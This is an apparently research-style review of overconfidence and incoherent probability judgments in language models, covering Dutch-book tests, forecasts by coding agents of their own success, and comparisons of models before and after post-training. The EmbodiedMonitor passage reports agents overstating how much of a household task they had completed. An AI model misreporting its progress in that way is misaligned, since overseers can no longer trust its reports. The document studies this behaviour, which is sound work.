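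Suppose two debaters each claim an 83% chance of winning. The bettor bets against both by selling half a ticket on each, for a total of 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.83 = $0.83. One side wins, so the bettor pays out $0.50 and keeps $0.33. That $0.33 profit matches the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any one number. The nearest coherent pair is 50% and 50%, which is 33 points below each debater's claim.

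For any two opposite claims with probabilities a and b, the sure profit is |a + b − 1| / 2. The pair's overconfidence gap is (a + b − 1) / 2, which is negative when the probabilities add up to less than 1. Two debaters who each claimed a 17% chance would also give the bettor a sure profit of $0.33, this time from buying both tickets. Since positive and negative gaps can cancel, a model can have a large average sure profit over many pairs and an average gap of zero.

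### Stock forecasts from fifteen models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), using 365,100 separate questions. The experimenters showed the model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a fresh session, where the model had no access to the other answers.

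In one case the model gave a 40.00% probability to a stock's return falling in the range just below zero, 38.33% to the range just above zero, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The probabilities for the separate ranges add up to only 78.33%. If tickets are priced at the model's probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 = $0.011 whatever the stock does.

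The average sure profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

This contrast comes partly from the measures. Next-day returns are mostly luck. If they follow a bell curve, a forecaster who knows the curve exactly will still average a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, so good forecasters can't score much better than others. A bettor can make a sure profit of 0.2 from a model that puts just one event and its opposite 20 points too high each. Those two errors add only about 2 × 0.2² / 14 = 0.006 to the model's Brier score. The sure profit is the more sensitive measure here, but a hundred times the sure profit doesn't mean a model is a hundred times worse at forecasting.

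The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had found a similar but less regular link using ten logical checks on questions about real events. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated with worse Brier scores on both of their question sets (0.92 and 0.71). For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to obey one rule, the forecasts followed that rule more closely but were not reliably more accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question also obeys the rule about opposites.

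The follow-up stock experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions that linked two stocks or two days made its forecasts less coherent. Extra questions can never reduce the sure profit, because the bettor can ignore the extra tickets. The experimenters therefore also compared question sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical links still gave more profit, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. These increases are small, but the model's usual sure profit is only 0.002.

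Irrelevant remarks had larger effects. The experimenters added a note from the person asking, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning, and most of the notes they tried increased incoherence. The largest increases, up to tenfold, came from a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark about feeling optimistic. Even if optimism about a stock is evidence, it should move the probability of a rise and the probability of a fall in opposite directions, which leaves them coherent.

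### Separate sessions and separate roles

When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one answer, they were coherent to within about a rounding error. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports the same pattern for political, economic and other real-world events. When each question was asked in a separate chat, a bettor could make a sure profit against the model's probabilities in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the share of such scenarios fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Models seem able to follow the rules of probability when the related numbers are in their context.

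Separate sessions are probably not the only reason debaters contradict each other. When debaters could see each other's bets, their closing bets still added up to 148%. But seeing an opponent's bet is different from having to supply both numbers, because a debater can disagree with its opponent. Andrews recommends testing coherence within one role, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. A debater that gives itself 83% and its opponent 17% is coherent. The incoherence appears only when we treat both debaters' answers as the opinion of one model.

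Contradictions between sessions show that a model is miscalibrated only if they remain when its answers are averaged. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that calibrated answers have to be coherent on average, but not in every case. This is because the average of a calibrated forecaster's answers to a question equals the frequency of the event, and frequencies always obey the rules of probability.

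An example from Kato shows that perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be inconsistent with one another. Suppose that an event happens half the time. Asked whether it will happen, a model always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Asked whether it will *not* happen, the model always says 50%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But each pair adds up to 150% when the event happens and 50% when it doesn't, so every pair gives a bettor a sure profit of 0.25, even though the average sum is 100%.

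Scattered violations are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, however many there are, but an excess that remains after averaging, like the one in the debates, is proof of it. Kato also shows that we can't tell from the excess which of the answers is wrong.

### Noise and lasting inconsistency

Some contradictions may only reflect the wording of the question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated these from lasting ones in seven recent models, using the law of total probability:

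P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), summed over the possible states z

One question is whether a textile plant will close, given reports from newspapers that may be careful or careless. The correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared its direct answer for the plant with the answer implied by its other probabilities. The mismatch is the difference between the two in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a mismatch of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

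Potash put a subset of the questions in three wordings. If a mismatch comes from the wording, it should scatter around zero as the wording changes. If the judgments themselves conflict, it should stay on one side. Over all the questions,

noise² = average variance of the mismatch across the three wordings

lasting² = average of (mean mismatch over the three wordings)² − noise² / 3

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three noisy numbers leaves a third of the noise variance. Suppose a model's mismatches are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on every question. The mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.01, so the lasting part is √(0.16 − 0.003), or about 0.40. If the mismatches are −0.6, 0 and 0.6 instead, the mean is zero and the number under the square root is negative, which Potash counts as no lasting inconsistency.

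| Model | Average mismatch (percentage points) | Rewording noise (log-odds) | Lasting mismatch (log-odds) | Average lean (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
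| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are within two points on average. The lasting mismatch is clearly above zero for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and also for GPT-6.1 Sol, where it is much smaller. Gemini and GLM have about the same noise, but averaging repeated answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency and leave much of Gemini's. With only 83 cases per model, the ranking of the lasting mismatches is uncertain.

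Larger mismatches between a model's answers went with larger errors in every model (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and a wording that led a model to reason for longer didn't change its coherence.

### Which way the errors point

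The last column of the table, which shows the lean, is the most relevant to the causes of overconfidence. A positive lean means the direct answer was higher than the one implied by the parts. The lean is positive for Haiku and DeepSeek and negative for Gemini, and in most models it is a small part of the lasting inconsistency. Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the failures come from each model's own training rather than a shared rule of thumb.

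A lean in this test is also different from overconfidence. A better sign of general inflation would be probabilities for the possible states that add up to more than 100%. If a model habitually added five points to every probability it stated, its probabilities for "careful" and "careless" would add up to 110%. In Potash's data, the median departure from 100% was at most two points for every model. These seven models therefore don't simply raise every probability they give, so any overconfidence in their own answers would need another cause.

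Even a total above 100% needn't mean overconfidence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of weather and political events, and found the same pattern of violations that psychologists find in people. They explain it by a pull towards the middle of the scale. In their model of human judgment, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior centered on 50%. If β is the strength of the prior and p the underlying belief, the average stated probability is

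(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose this works out to 0.8p + 0.1. Someone who believes three rival outcomes have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% will then state 58%, 34% and 18%. These add up to 110%, even though the person understates the favorite's chance. With only two outcomes, the distortions cancel, so beliefs of 90% and 10% become 82% and 18%, which still add up to 100%. A pull towards the middle therefore can't produce two debaters who both expect to win.

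A model's confidence in its own answers does err in one direction, toward overconfidence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a Qwen reasoning model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and state its confidence after each answer. For each question, they added up its confidence in all the different answers it gave. At most one could be right, so the total should have been 1, but it missed 1 by about 5 on average. A total can't be negative, so misses that large must come from totals above 1. Much as in the debates, separate runs of one model contradict each other, and each run's stated confidence is close to certainty.

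However, the bias may come from being shown any claim, whether or not the model wrote it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that a model that knows little about a subject treats being asked about a claim as evidence for it. It might give a 60% chance that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that the actor was born in 1990, just because each question mentioned that date. They had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time, using the P(True) method. Its total confidence across the candidates was higher, on average, for questions it had answered wrongly, as their proposal predicts. Their remedy divides the confidence in an answer by the total for that answer and its rivals, so 60% out of 120% becomes 50%.

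One could test for this suggestibility in a debate by asking each debater, in a separate session, how likely its opponent is to win. A suggestible debater would give both sides high chances that add up to more than 100%. A debater that only overrates itself would give its opponent a low chance, so its two estimates would add up to about 100%.

### Consequences for the two explanations

Neither explanation accounts for the mismatches in Potash's data, which go in both directions. A reward for sounding sure should push confidence up, and so should copying people who sound too sure. But the mismatches are evidence against only the broadest version of each explanation, in which a model has learned to write high numbers whenever someone asks for a probability. A model could still have learned to be sure of its own answers in particular, because raters could have rewarded confidence attached to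 an answer, and people mostly write "I'm certain" about their own claims.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the human-like pattern they found comes from training on next-word prediction. That would be similar to the imitation explanation, but the pattern is a pull towards 50%, which is close to the opposite of overconfidence. Their models had also been post-trained to follow instructions in a chat, so we can't tell from the experiment which stage of training produced the pattern.

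Matta and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3.1 70B with one that had further training on human preferences. With the extra training, violations of the rule for combining probabilities grew by 15% and confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the calibration error fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models and 200 questions per task. The comparison also measured confidence as the share of repeated answers that agreed, so it shows little about whether the extra training changed the confidence that the model states.

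## Predictions of a model's own success scored against results

Checking a model's forecasts against one another can prove that some are wrong, but experimenters need results to tell which ones. They ask the model how likely it is to complete each task, have it attempt the tasks, and compare its forecasts with its success rate. Most use programming tasks, because automatic tests can check whether a program works.

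### Coding agents before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Coding agents are models that work in steps, using tools such as a command line. A solution changes 107 lines of code on average, across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

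The experimenters used the same model as the agent that did the work and as the estimator of the agent's chance of success. Before the work, the estimator received the task and could read the existing code but not run it. During the work, it judged the agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code changes). In a second version of this review, the experimenters prompted it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

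| Average estimate of success (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| After 50% | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| After 75% | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Reviewing it for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |

Seventeen of the 18 averages are too high. The exception is Claude's average three-quarters of the way through the work, which was 10 points too low. Since the tasks are the same in every row, a calibrated model would have the same average in every row. Claude's average fell from 64% to 17%, then rose to 61% once there was a finished patch to look at. The prompts may account for some of this swing, because the one used during the work included a question about signs of confusion.

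Kaddour and colleagues call the falling confidence "cold feet". It carried almost no information about the outcome. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points).

The estimates made before the work separated successes from failures a little better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewer had more information. The early estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 against the reviews' 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. One possible reason is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. For a task in the qutebrowser web browser, the early estimate was 45%, because the solution needed the exact name of a setting that the model couldn't look up. The reviewer then saw a tidy patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty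 is large (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's early estimates), so the pattern is only suggestive.

Looking for bugs cut the overconfidence gap by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review. Whether the estimates became more accurate or just lower depended on the model. GPT's estimates dropped by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on broken ones, so subtracting a constant would have had about the same effect. Gemini's dropped by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that those two models found some real bugs. However, there were so few tasks that these differences could be due to chance.

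Even the bug-hunting reviews had worse Brier scores (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26) than predicting the model's true success rate for every task, which would score 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Asking several models doesn't make the predictions reliable either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Unlike the debaters, these reviewers had no side to defend, so arguing for a side can't be the only source of overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini also overrated each other's patches.

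### Contracts with a dollar at stake

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. The experimenters turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before estimating. The prompt warned that a failure could be "a very costly mistake", but every model still overestimated its success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

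In the second experiment, the model acted as a contractor. In each of 512 runs, it received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, which stayed in its context for later offers. Half of the contracts were problems that all the tested models could solve and half were problems that they all failed, so a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the solvable problems would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

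Only some models learned from failure. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts about as often as before and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Being more selective was enough to raise its profit. For example, if 70% of the contracts in a model's preferred half are solvable, the model earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 20 cents per offer by accepting only that half.

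Every model's average estimate stayed above 50% through the ninth offer. The starting estimates were a bigger mistake than the failure to drop below 50%, because eight results at most are not much evidence. If a model starts at 80% and gives that estimate the weight of 20 past tasks, four successes and four failures should lower it only to (16 + 4) / 28 = 71%.

The decisions themselves were sensible given the estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that each model accepted contracts almost exactly when its stated chance was above some threshold, which could vary with its profit so far. At the threshold t, a rational contractor with wealth w is indifferent:

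t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the value that it places on a given amount of money. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 70% at zero wealth gives u(−1) = −0.7 / 0.3 = −2.3, so losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as winning one. All the models were averse to risk in this way. Their decisions were still worse than they could have been, because the estimates behind them were too high. A contractor that gives itself 80% on contracts it completes half the time expects to make 60 cents on each and makes nothing.

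This is some evidence that a model's stated confidence guides what it does, which was unclear from the debate bets. However, the models wrote the estimate and then the decision in the same reply, so they may just have made the decision consistent with the estimate. Asking for the two in separate sessions would be a better test.

### Confidence that rises and confidence that falls

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times and estimated its chance of success after every use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the experimenters had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they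 eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts moved in the opposite direction. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, controlled a simulated person doing household tasks, such as finding and eating a piece of bread. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the person drop what they were holding. Each model forecast which parts of the task it would complete and gave the probability that its list was exactly right.

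Before starting, the models forecast almost complete success. Their forecasts then fell towards the real outcome but were still too high at the end. Between the first forecast and the final review, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all eight models, from 14–55 points to 9–35 points.

In the same runs, the models also reported which parts of the task they had completed. These reports became less accurate, and late in the work they overstated completion by 11 to 22 points. Models counted eating an eggplant as progress towards eating bread, or inferred from an empty hand that they had eaten the bread when the bread was on the floor. A model's predictions of how a task will end can therefore become more realistic even as its reports of how much it has done become less accurate.

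Failure was more visible in the household experiment than in the coding one. The household tasks allowed between 2 and 15 rounds, so having one round left and half the task undone was a sign of failure. The simulator also returned error messages, which lowered the models' confidence. When a model judged that it had made progress, its confidence rose, even if it was wrong. The coding agents rarely ran out of tool uses, and the tests that decided their success ran only after they had submitted their work. A coding agent whose every edit looks like progress would therefore grow more confident until it submits. The rising bets in debates also fit this explanation, since a model finishes more work with each speech but gets no result.

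The two experiments also used different models, tasks and prompts, so this is a guess. The household forecasts also started so high that they had little room to rise. An experimenter could test the guess by giving the same agents the same coding tasks and showing the test results to only half of them.

An agent's confidence can seem to predict failure because it tracks the length of the run or the difficulty of the task. Failing agents tend to run longer, so a late step is itself a sign of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports that in three text-based environments, a predictor using only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. To control for these effects, the paper compares attempts at the same task at the same step. After training on its own outcomes, a small Qwen model could recognize from the first step which tasks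 it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five models of 27 billion to a trillion parameters and concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure on long tasks. The finding that coding agents judge their chances best before they start is only weak evidence against this, because those early estimates had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, and guessing would score 0.5.

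### Harder tasks and weaker models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success five times per task. The researchers averaged these estimates and measured the true success rate over 32 attempts. Each forecast in the table is the success rate plus the reported gap.

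| Tasks | Model | Actual success (%) | Average forecast (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set (TBLite) | GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 86 | 13 |
| | Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 77 | 22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 80 | 38 |
| Harder set (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | GLM-5.2 | 62.3 | 77 | 15 |
| | Tmax-9B | 31.5 | 56 | 24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 63 | 41 |

Success rates fell by 10 to 24 points from the easier set of tasks to the harder one, but the models lowered their forecasts almost as much, so the gaps between predicted and actual success grew by only 2 or 3 points.

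This lets us check the innocent explanation of overestimation that Moore and Healy gave for people, in which a sensible forecaster mixes a prior expectation with a noisy impression of the task. If the prior has weight v, the average gap is

gap = v × (prior − actual success)

and moving to harder tasks increases the gap by v times the fall in success. For Qwen3.5-9B the gap grew by 3 points while success fell by 20.4, so v is about 0.15. But then a gap of 38 points on the easier set requires a prior of 42 + 38 / 0.15, or roughly 300%. For GLM-5.2, the same calculation gives about 140%. No prior can be above 100%, so a pull towards an optimistic prior can't produce these gaps by itself, at least if its weight is the same on both sets. Most of the excess looks like a fixed amount that each model adds whatever the difficulty.

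The gap between predicted and actual success varies between models, and differences in how many tasks they solve don't fully explain it. Tmax-9B succeeded on 31.5% of the harder set and Qwen3.5-9B on 42% of the easier set, but Tmax-9B's gap was 14 points smaller.

The forecasts depend to some extent on the model's own ability. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another task, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

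### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can shrink even if the model gets no better at predicting which of its answers are right. Suppose a model assigns 90% to every answer and gets 50 out of 100 right. Its gap is 40 points and its Brier score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41. If its successor also assigns 90% to every answer but gets 80 right, the gap falls to 10 points and the Brier score falls to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. The AUROC is 0.5 for both models because each gives its right and wrong answers the same probability.

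A third model gets only 50 answers right. It gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are right. With no gap and an AUROC of 0.90, it has become better at predicting its own success without becoming more accurate.

Of the two small terminal models, Tmax-9B has a smaller gap between its average forecast and its success rate on the easier set than Qwen3.5-9B, mostly because it solves more tasks. Its success rate is 13 points higher, while its average forecast is about 3 points lower.

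For frontier models, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives figures on 2,500 very hard academic questions. Models state a confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error:

error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² ), summed over the bins b

This measure is similar to the ECE but gives more weight to large errors, and it is never smaller than the overconfidence gap. A model that gave 100% confidence every time would have an error about equal to its share of wrong answers, which the table's last column shows for comparison. The first row comes from the August 2025 version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, and the rest come from the late 2026 version.

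| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Most accurate, late 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| Second most accurate, late 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Least accurate | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |

The errors are shrinking, and higher accuracy explains much of the drop. Models with less than 10% accuracy have errors of 69 to 89, and those above 40% have errors of 20 to 51. Between the leaders of 2025 and 2026, the error fell by 11 points, while the error of an always-certain model with the same accuracy would have fallen by about 30. The newer leader's error is therefore closer to that of an always-certain model.

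Two models with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, have very different calibration errors, 20 and 51 respectively. The better-calibrated one can't be more than 20 points overconfident on average, so a frontier model can have a much smaller gap between confidence and accuracy without answering more questions correctly. Scale Labs lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it marks as new. The strongest models of late 2026 are also more accurate than any in the table (Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% on a refined 1,000-question version of the exam), so the table's calibration errors aren't estimates for them.

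The way the exam's makers chose questions also exaggerates the early errors. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed it. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 80% to each of 100 questions and got 80 right, it would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on an exam made of the 20 it got wrong. The filter has less effect on later models, which make different mistakes, so some of the decline would have happened even if nobody had improved calibration.

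### Why the scores don't identify the cause

In these experiments, models almost always overestimated their own success. In the forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues and Suvarna and colleagues collected before the work began, the overestimate ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 on the easier terminal tasks to 77 points for Gemini 3 Pro on coding. Its size depended much more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This is consistent with both the reward-bias explanation and the imitation explanation, because a model would overestimate by a similar amount on easy and hard tasks whether it learned to sound sure from reward or by copying confident people.

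The differences between models also don't identify the cause of overconfidence. Two models with equal accuracy and very different calibration errors probably differ in their training text, post-training and size, and the scores can't show which of these matters. The effect of the bug-hunting prompt could come from post-training, if raters rewarded critical answers to requests for criticism, or from the training text, which contains many skeptical code reviews.

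Some of the overconfidence on coding tasks might come from the tests. If a test checks a detail that the task description leaves out, a patch that fails only on that detail will look right to any careful reader. This can't explain why Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success on a task that it never solved and GLM-5.2 usually did. But comparing forecasts with results can't show how much of the gap between them comes from the benchmark and how much from the model. Comparing versions of one model from before and after a stage of training, on the same tasks, would at least hold the benchmark fixed.

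## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Developers of open models often publish both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained one. Researchers can give both the same questions to see whether overconfidence appears before or after post-training. If the base model is already overconfident, reward models can't be the whole cause, because none has influenced it yet. Overconfidence that appears only after post-training can't come entirely from copying the original training text.

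In terms of the overconfidence gap,

final gap = base gap + change during supervised fine-tuning + change during preference training or reinforcement learning

Reward models act directly only in the last term. Imitation acts in more than the first term, because supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate, using example answers instead of web text. Those answers may come from another model. If a biased reward model made that other model overconfident, fine-tuning could pass the overconfidence on to a model that was never trained with a reward model.

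A base model can also continue a text in many voices, such as a nervous student's or a television pundit's, but post-training mostly limits it to a helpful expert's. If experts in the training text sound very sure of themselves, the model could become overconfident during post-training and still be imitating people. An increase in overconfidence after the base stage is therefore evidence mainly against a simple form of the imitation explanation, in which a model states confidence the way the average writer does.

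### The comparisons of 2022 to 2024

The first results, from models that are now several generations old, suggested that post-training causes overconfidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the token probabilities of large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found the same for GPT-4's base model, and worse calibration after post-training. Post-training is now the standard explanation, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats it with little qualification. But both results concern token probabilities, so they don't show what a base model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

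Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared the wording of models' answers instead. They gave exam questions to three GPT-3 models: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with preference training. They counted hedges ("I think") and strengtheners ("I'm certain") in the answers. The base and supervised fine-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the preference-trained model used more strengtheners than hedges. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way.

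This doesn't fit well with the simple form of the imitation explanation, since a model that had only learned to copy text used more hedges than strengtheners. But counting these words doesn't measure calibration. In the same paper's test of nine publicly available models, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. Using more strengtheners is therefore partly justified for a model that gets more questions right.

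Leng and colleagues compared confidence scores within two pairs of published models. In each pair, one version had only supervised fine-tuning and the other also had preference training. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Scores from the versions with only supervised fine-tuning were spread fairly widely, but after preference training they were concentrated at the top of the scale. This happened both with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training with a reward model, and with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

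The results of their main experiment are less clear. They trained their own PPO version of Llama 3 8B and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They say PPO made calibration worse, but in their table the ECE is lower (better) after PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the changes were mostly tiny, and some were increases and others decreases.

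The ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose. On school arithmetic with reasoning, Llama's accuracy went from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if no bin is underconfident. On that assumption, average confidence on the arithmetic problems was 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after it. Across the twelve comparisons, it rose by about one point on average, from levels already between 86% and 99%.

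In this experiment, most of the overconfidence was already there when PPO began. It could have come from the base model, which Leng and colleagues didn't include, or from the fine-tuning examples. Zhu and colleagues (2023), whom Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, name instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration.

### Six models in three versions

Most comparisons change both the model and the prompt format: the base model gets plain text, while the tuned model gets the chat format, which marks off the user's message from the assistant's reply. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of tuning and format by testing the base model on plain text, the tuned model on the same plain text, and the tuned model in the chat format. They used a small and a large model from each of three families, and multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

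One experiment measured the token probabilities of the letters A to D. Another presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, for example as a percentage. The table gives the ECE for both.

| Model | Token probability: base | Tuned | Tuned, chat format | Stated percentage: base | Tuned | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
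| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Tuning raises the ECE of token probabilities by 13 points on average, and the chat format raises it by less than 3. Tuning also raises accuracy by about 4 points, even as it worsens calibration. The increase in ECE from tuning varies widely between models. It is 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 for Gemma 3 4B, which alone accounts for two-fifths of the total increase. For the two Llama models, the chat format raises ECE about as much as tuning does.

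With stated percentages, by contrast, the base models already have an average ECE of 0.39, about two-thirds of the tuned models' error in the chat format. With token probabilities, the base models' error is only a little over a quarter of the tuned models' error. Post-training therefore appears to add most of the error in token probabilities but only about a third of the error in stated percentages.

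The two halves of the table probably use different scoring methods, although the paper describes both experiments as scoring all four options. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B gets 58% of the questions right and has a Brier score of 0.42 on token probabilities. At that accuracy, the Brier score for four probabilities that add up to at most 1 couldn't be higher than about 0.35. A model with the same accuracy that was always certain would score 0.42 if only its chosen answers were scored, so the token-probability figures look like scores for the chosen answer.

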